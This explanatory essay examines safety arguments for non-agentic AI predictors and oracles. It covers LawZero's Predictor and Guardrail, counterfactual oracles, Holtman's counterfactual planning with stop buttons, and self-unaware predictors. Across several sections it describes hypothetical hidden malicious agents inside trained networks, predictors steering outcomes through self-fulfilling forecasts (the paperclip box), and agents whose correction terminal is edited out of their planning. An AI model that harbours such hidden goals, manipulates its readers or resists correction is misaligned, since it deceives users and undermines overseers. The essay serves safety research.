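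In a 2019 paper, Hubinger and others warned of this kind of accident, in which a trained network might contain an optimiser with goals that its training objective never specified. Bengio and colleagues respond by bounding the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They group predictors by training loss, take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and multiply it by the largest factor by which training could increase that share within a group. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it a thousandfold, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

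To explain why the initial share should be tiny, they imagine a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the Guardrail to wrongly approve 100 messages to each. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1 in 100, the probability of all 10,000 errors occurring would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

They stress that this figure is illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. A single misunderstanding could cause all the errors. If the Guardrail wrongly learned that flattery is harmless, it might approve every one of those messages, and the whole pattern would be about as probable as that one mistake. The bound is therefore only as reassuring as the evidence that such shared mistakes are rare, and they say that neither of its two factors can be calculated directly in practice.

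One proposed test of the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare is to train many Predictors independently and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

The posterior itself might also give high probability to a theory that contains a hidden agent, a concern Paul Christiano raised in 2016. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper answers that longer theories have lower prior probabilities. Adding 10 bits of instructions for an agent makes a theory's prior probability 1,024 times lower, and a complicated plan would need many more bits. The 2026 paper adds that if the evidence did support a malicious agent, the exact posterior would predict the harm that agent would do, so the Guardrail would withhold more answers. But a network that only approximates the posterior could still underestimate that harm.

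A related objection is that a network may contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. In LawZero's design, an Explainer proposes relevant statements in ordinary language. The Predictor assigns each one a probability and uses these probabilities in its final answer, so people can inspect part of its reasoning. Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves the problem only partly, because the network may contain knowledge that it can't express in words.

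Even if the Predictor has no goals, the system around it can have them. A user could repeatedly ask what an expert agent would do next and carry out each answer, making the Predictor part of an agent. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that its safety case doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. The claim of non-agency therefore applies only to the Predictor, not to a Scaffold that picks the least harmful forecast.

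## Does either operation make the system believe something false?

To answer a no-effect query, a system has to reason from a premise that is usually false, because depositors read nearly every forecast, but it doesn't have to believe that premise. Some designs involve more than this kind of reasoning, and a few can leave a system with false beliefs about the world.

Here, a system "believes" a statement if it gives the statement a high probability and relies on that probability whenever it answers, plans or learns. The word implies nothing about consciousness.

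### Supposing without believing

In the Guardrail example, depositors read the forecast in 9,720 weeks out of 10,000. The probability of a run is 0.198 in a week picked at random, 0.371 given that the forecast went unread, and 0.14 if something unrelated to the bank keeps people from reading it. All three figures come from one causal model. They are correct even in a week when every depositor has read the forecast, because none of them is a claim that it went unread. Likewise, a fair die has a one-in-three chance of showing six given that it shows an even number, and throwing a three doesn't make that false.

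Calculating the 0.371 or the 0.14 doesn't change the model either. The probability of an unread forecast is 0.028 before and after the query.

Philosophers also recognise an attitude between supposing and believing, called acceptance. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, distinguishes it from belief and from mere supposition or pretence, and argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. For example, a central bank planning a rescue fund might assume that every depositor will withdraw, even if it forecasts far fewer withdrawals, because a fund that ran out of cash would be useless. *Belief and contextual acceptance* (2010) develops a formal model of the distinction between belief and acceptance, in which people can rationally shift their probabilities to change what they accept in a context.

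Three tests help show whether an assumption has become a belief. The first is to ask the system about something else, such as whether the bank is weak, and see whether the assumption has affected the answer. The second is to ask, without any supposition, how likely people are to read the forecast. A system that had only supposed the forecast was unread should answer 0.972. The third is to give the system new evidence and check whether it draws the right conclusion.

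| Design | Does the assumption affect other queries? | Does it guide answers or actions when nobody asks for it? | Does it distort learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supposition made for one query | No | No | No |
| An oracle scored only on erased answers | Yes, all of them | Yes | Not if the oracle treats past answers as read |
| An agent with an edited planning model | Yes, in every plan | Yes, it guides actions | No |
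| A predictor that leaves out its own influence | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it learns from events that its answers changed |

A supposition made for one query passes all three tests if the system works as intended. LawZero's Predictor keeps no memory between queries, which removes one way for an assumption to affect later answers. A trained network could still treat a supposition as a fact, so developers would have to run the tests to find out whether it does.

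### What a false belief costs

Suppose the forecaster tests its alarm in weeks chosen at random, so that the alarm carries no information about the bank. Depositors read a test alarm, and a run follows. As in the earlier alarm example, a run after an alarm has probability 0.8 at a weak bank and 0.2 at a sound one. The probability that the bank is weak is therefore

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

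A system that believes nobody read the alarm would use the probabilities for an unread forecast, 0.5 and 0.05:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.714

Sound banks rarely suffer runs when nobody reads an alarm, so the system overestimates the chance that the bank is weak. It attributes the run to the bank's condition, although the alarm may have caused it.

The mistaken system also overestimates the probability of weakness if no run follows, giving 0.116 instead of 0.059. A random test should leave the estimate at 0.2 on average, because the test can't be expected in advance to raise it. The correct calculation averages 0.2, but the mistaken system's average rises to about 0.31.

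The error carries over into later forecasts. If the bank survives and its condition stays the same, the probability of a run in a later week with an unread forecast is 0.275, but the mistaken system would say 0.371. (The 0.714 and 0.371 match the figures for the regulator's withheld forecasts by coincidence. Weak banks are ten times as likely as sound ones to have a forecast withheld, and also ten times as likely to suffer a run when the forecast goes unread.)

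A system that only supposes that the alarm went unread keeps the correct probability of 0.5 that the bank is weak. If someone asks whether the run would have happened anyway, the system can combine that figure with the earlier probabilities of a run, 0.625 for a weak bank and 0.25 for a sound one, and answer about 0.44.

A Predictor that really believed nobody reads its answers would also disable LawZero's Guardrail. It would predict the same outcomes whether a forecast was published or withheld, so the Scaffold would release even the forecast that raised the log-odds of a run by 0.43.

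### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

The counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only for erased answers, is harder to classify. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe it as choosing its answer as if it expected that nobody would ever read it. In a separate paper on controlling agents through their rewards, they show how an agent can behave this way without holding a false belief.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call the method "effective disbelief" in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. In their first example, an agent that is certain a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent that thinks the coin is fair will do the same if it gets a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, because losing the bet then doesn't reduce its reward.

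The general proof takes one step. Let z be the probability of some event, c the fixed reward if it happens, and V the agent's expected reward if it doesn't. An agent that thinks the event impossible maximises V, while an agent with the fixed reward maximises

zc + (1 − z)V

If the agent can't affect z, the same behaviour maximises both. For the oracle, the event is that people read its answer, and the fixed reward is zero. At an erasure rate of 1 per cent, the oracle therefore gives the same answer as one that is certain of erasure, although it may correctly believe there is a 99 per cent chance that people will read the answer.

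Armstrong and O'Rourke also apply the method to a robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later earns rewards for serving drinks to anyone with a wristband. In 1 per cent of cases, a human checks the person's age and penalises the robot for any mistake. The robot earns the most by giving everyone a wristband, with an average reward of 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to people who look old enough. If its rewards count only when a human checks, it gives wristbands and drinks only to people who look old enough, as if it expected a check every time.

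If the two kinds of agent behave identically, it may seem pointless to say that only one has a false belief. When someone asks how likely people are to read its answer, the oracle's best reply is zero, even if that is false, because it earns a reward only when nobody reads the answer. Every answer it gives depends on erasure, so its ordinary answers can't show what it believes without that assumption.

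But the equivalence holds only for a fixed reward and a single event. If developers also began rewarding published answers for accuracy, an oracle with accurate beliefs could take its readers into account immediately. An oracle that was certain nobody would read its answers would keep ignoring the effect of readers until it learned otherwise. The calculations also differ if the oracle finds out that people have read its answer. Calculating the expected reward then involves dividing by zero for the oracle that was certain this wouldn't happen, while the oracle with accurate beliefs can earn no further reward.

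Past answers can also reveal the difference. Suppose last week's test alarm was read and a run followed, and the oracle must now forecast another run at the same bank. It forecasts 0.275 if it treats only its present answer as unread, but 0.371 if it believes that nobody has ever read its answers. When the operators erase the present answer and score it, the false belief increases the expected squared error by about 0.009. Training on erased answers therefore discourages the oracle from assuming that its past answers were unread too.

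Someone who sees only the oracle's current forecasts may be unable to tell what it believes. This matters a great deal if developers want to use the same network to estimate how people will react to a published answer, but little if they need only those forecasts.

### A planning model that differs from the learned one

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an agent with two models. The agent learns the first from its observations, then edits it to make the second, which it uses for planning. It finds the action that works best in the planning model and performs that action in the real world.

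One of the designs has an emergency stop button that works in the real world but does nothing in the agent's planning model, so the agent has no direct incentive to protect the button. In another design, the agent plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, although it will go on acting indefinitely.

Holtman deliberately edits the planning model to make it inaccurate. The edits don't distort learning, because the agent's observations come from the real world and it never copies the edits back into the learned model. But the agent uses the planning model to choose every action, so the model is more than a supposition made to answer one question. It resembles acceptance in Bratman's sense, since the agent relies on it to plan but not to learn.

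An agent's actions alone don't show that it has a false belief about its stop button, even if it ignores the button. One could object that an agent's beliefs are whatever guides its actions, so an agent that ignores the button must believe that the button does nothing. But the same behaviour can fit many combinations of beliefs and goals. Holtman points out that one can make any behaviour look rational by writing a reward function that rewards exactly that behaviour.

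Holtman also distinguishes a model used as a theory from one used as a specification. Suppose that in a model of a dice game, a player's score is the sum of two dice, and a player throws two ones but records a score of 12. This refutes the model if it is a theory of how people play, but if it specifies the rules, the player has made a mistake. The planning model specifies how the agent should choose its actions, so a working stop button doesn't refute it.

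Even so, an inaccurate planning model can cause problems. Another of Holtman's agents has a terminal through which people can correct its goals, but in its planning model, future corrections have no effect. Although this edit concerns only the terminal, it can also change the agent's predictions about people. In simulations of a similar agent, the people in the planning model attacked the agent because their terminal didn't work. Holtman warns that such conflicts in the plan can have counterintuitive effects on the real agent's behavior.

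Holtman's version of the counterfactual oracle has a different weakness. In its planning model, people always see a blank screen, but its records contain no such case, so the learned model must estimate how they would react. Holtman suggests using records of people who received an answer to a different question, since that answer told them nothing about the present one. If the estimate is wrong, the oracle has an ordinary false belief about people's reactions, even though it doesn't believe they will actually see a blank screen.

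### Predictors that do not model themselves

In the designs discussed so far, the system can have an accurate model and set part of it aside. Other proposals leave the system's own influence out of its only model.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, explains why this is difficult. An agent that is part of the world has to reason about itself as one more physical system, whereas an agent outside its environment can model that environment in full without reasoning about itself.

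*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes keeping a predictor in the outsider's position by giving it a world model with no concept of "me". If the predictor ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that an AI project was using that computer, but it wouldn't conclude that it was the project. Users could ask it for the least improbable way someone might discover a cure for cancer within ten years.

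In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, the forum writer John_Maxwell (2019) expects ordinary machine learning to produce something similar by default. The Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary prediction machine, might learn that a machine of that name exists, but would model it like any other object. John_Maxwell calls this "dualist", after the philosophical view that the mind is separate from the physical world.

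A predictor can leave its own influence out of its model without believing anything false. Suppose the model includes the bank's condition and whether a run happens, but not the forecast. From the Guardrail example's records, the predictor would learn that a run has probability 0.59 at a weak bank and about 0.10 at a sound one, or 0.198 overall. These figures are correct for ordinary weeks because they already include depositors' usual reactions.

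A predictor that includes the forecast but treats it as having no effect does have a false belief. It would give a weak bank a run probability of 0.59 whether or not depositors read the forecast, when the correct probability is 0.6 if they read it and 0.5 if they don't. We can distinguish this predictor from the ignorant one by asking each for both probabilities. The mistaken predictor gives equal values, while the ignorant one has no basis for telling the two probabilities apart.

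Ignorance can also lead to mistakes when circumstances change. If the forecaster stopped publishing, the probability of a run would fall to 0.14, but a predictor that relied on past frequencies would keep predicting 0.198 until it had enough weeks of new data.

In a comment on John_Maxwell's post, Vanessa Kosoy describes a predictor with a false belief that, in the long run, never causes a failed forecast. Each round, it predicts either A or B. If it predicts A, A happens 99 per cent of the time and B happens otherwise. If it predicts B, B always happens. The predictor falsely assumes that A has a fixed probability, whatever it predicts. It estimates that probability from past rounds and uses the estimate to choose its next prediction at random.

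If the predictor says B in a fraction f of rounds, then B happens in a fraction

f + 0.01(1 − f)

This is greater than f unless f is already 1. At f = 0.5, for example, B happens in 50.5 per cent of rounds. The predictor therefore raises its estimate for B and predicts it more often, until it predicts B almost every time. Kosoy argues that this happens as long as the predictor initially gives some probability to every range of possible frequencies.

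By then, nearly all the predictor's forecasts come true. But its model implies that B would have been just as likely if the predictor had forecast A, when in fact A would almost certainly have happened. Accurate forecasts can therefore hide a false belief about what caused the outcomes. The predictor has also steered events towards B without modelling its own influence, so leaving that influence out of the model doesn't necessarily make a predictor safe.

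The problem depends on learning from outcomes that the predictor has affected. In another comment, Lukas Finnveden argues that training a predictor on such outcomes would favour versions that account for their own influence and find self-fulfilling answers. He agrees that the predictor would probably remain dualist if the training data were fixed in advance. John_Maxwell replies that training on affected outcomes is closer to reinforcement learning, which the post wasn't proposing. LawZero's consequence-invariance rule is also meant to exclude such training.

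A capable predictor might not remain unaware of itself, even with fixed data. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* argues that knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it. Another recalls a company that removed personal details from its advertising data to meet a legal standard, then found it could still narrow any customer's identity down to about three people. Removing every clue to a predictor's existence from its data could be similarly hard.

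In a comment on the Predict-O-Matic post, evhub gives another reason for doubt. A network that models a predictor like itself needs information about how that predictor works, and its own prediction machinery already contains this information. Training tends to favour simpler networks, so the network may learn to reuse that machinery to model the predictor and identify the predictor with itself. John_Maxwell answers that a model doesn't automatically know its own code, just as having a brain doesn't make someone a neuroscientist. Neither tested this experimentally.

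A predictor could also have a belief about itself that becomes true because it holds it. The commenter Bunthut imagines a predictor that models itself as a metal box on someone's desk, and believes that the box always gives the self-fulfilling answer that leads to the most paperclips. Its owner asks how likely their digital records are to last 100 years. The box's answer affects how carefully the owner protects the records, and so how likely they are to last. If the records seem unsafe, the owner will use more paper and need more paperclips. The predictor therefore expects the box to give the lowest self-fulfilling survival probability. Given that expectation, this probability is the correct forecast, so the predictor gives it.

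*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* says it is extremely unlikely that a predictor would wrongly come to believe it was manipulative. As a precaution, the post suggests asking how a group with no access to any AI oracle might make the desired discovery. This is another no-effect query, so even a predictor with no concept of itself may need this kind of query.

### Does intervening suppose a miracle?

Conditioning on the forecast going unread means supposing something that happens in some weeks, whereas intervening means supposing that something overrides the usual process. If such an override has never happened, intervening may seem to require belief in a kind of miracle.

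However, a system can suppose something without believing it, whether or not it is possible. If every depositor has read this week's forecast, both suppositions are false. The 0.14 comes from facts about how often the actual bank is weak and how its depositors behave without a forecast. It doesn't require the regulator's usual process to fail. Some interventions also have real counterparts, such as the server faults that hid 100 forecasts regardless of the bank's condition.

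If the system came to believe what it had only supposed, conditioning would distort its view of the bank more than intervening would. In a week when depositors have read the forecast, the probability that the bank is weak is about 0.185. A system that mistakenly conditioned on the forecast being unread would put that probability at 0.714, while one that mistakenly assumed an intervention had kept the forecast unread would put it at 0.2. Both would also misjudge the probability of a run, which is 0.193 in such a week, with the first system putting it at 0.371 and the second at 0.14.

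The objection does raise a problem about accuracy. If depositors know that the regulator withholds forecasts only for weak banks, an intervention that hides a sound bank's forecast may lead them to think the bank is weak and withdraw their money. The answer of 0.14 would then be wrong, as with the televised ban, even if the system never believed the intervention had happened.

### True answers that mislead

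A system with no false beliefs can still lead its readers to believe something false. In the earlier example, publishing the no-effect answer of 0.14 raises the probability of a run to 0.21. If the forecaster calls 0.14 simply "the probability of a run", depositors will underestimate the risk. Runs would occur in about 21 of 100 such weeks, so anyone checking the record might also wrongly conclude that the system had miscalculated.

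Some philosophers have suggested that people who report bizarre beliefs are mistaking their imaginings for beliefs. Neil Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, thinks that some of these reports are simply insincere but that others may fit this description, and he considers why such imaginings could do harm even if no one seriously believes them. The parallel with a predictor is only partial, because the predictor needn't confuse a supposition with a belief. The confusion can arise when someone presents its answer as an ordinary forecast.

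Some answers remain useful after people read them, even if the probabilities change. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if its best answer is the same whether or not people receive it. Suppose an oracle has to name which of two banks is more likely to suffer a run, and the probabilities are 0.14 and 0.05 if nobody reads the forecast. If naming either bank adds 0.07 to its probability, the first bank is the better answer whether or not people read the forecast. But if naming the second bank would instead raise its probability to 0.35, the second becomes the answer most likely to come true once people read it.

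When a question asks for a probability, the simplest safeguard is to publish the supposition with the number. "If nobody read this forecast, the probability of a run would be 14 per cent" remains true after publication, unlike "the probability of a run is 14 per cent". Readers or journalists may still drop the "if" clause. In LawZero's design, the Scaffold would have to add the supposition, because even an honest Predictor returns only the number.
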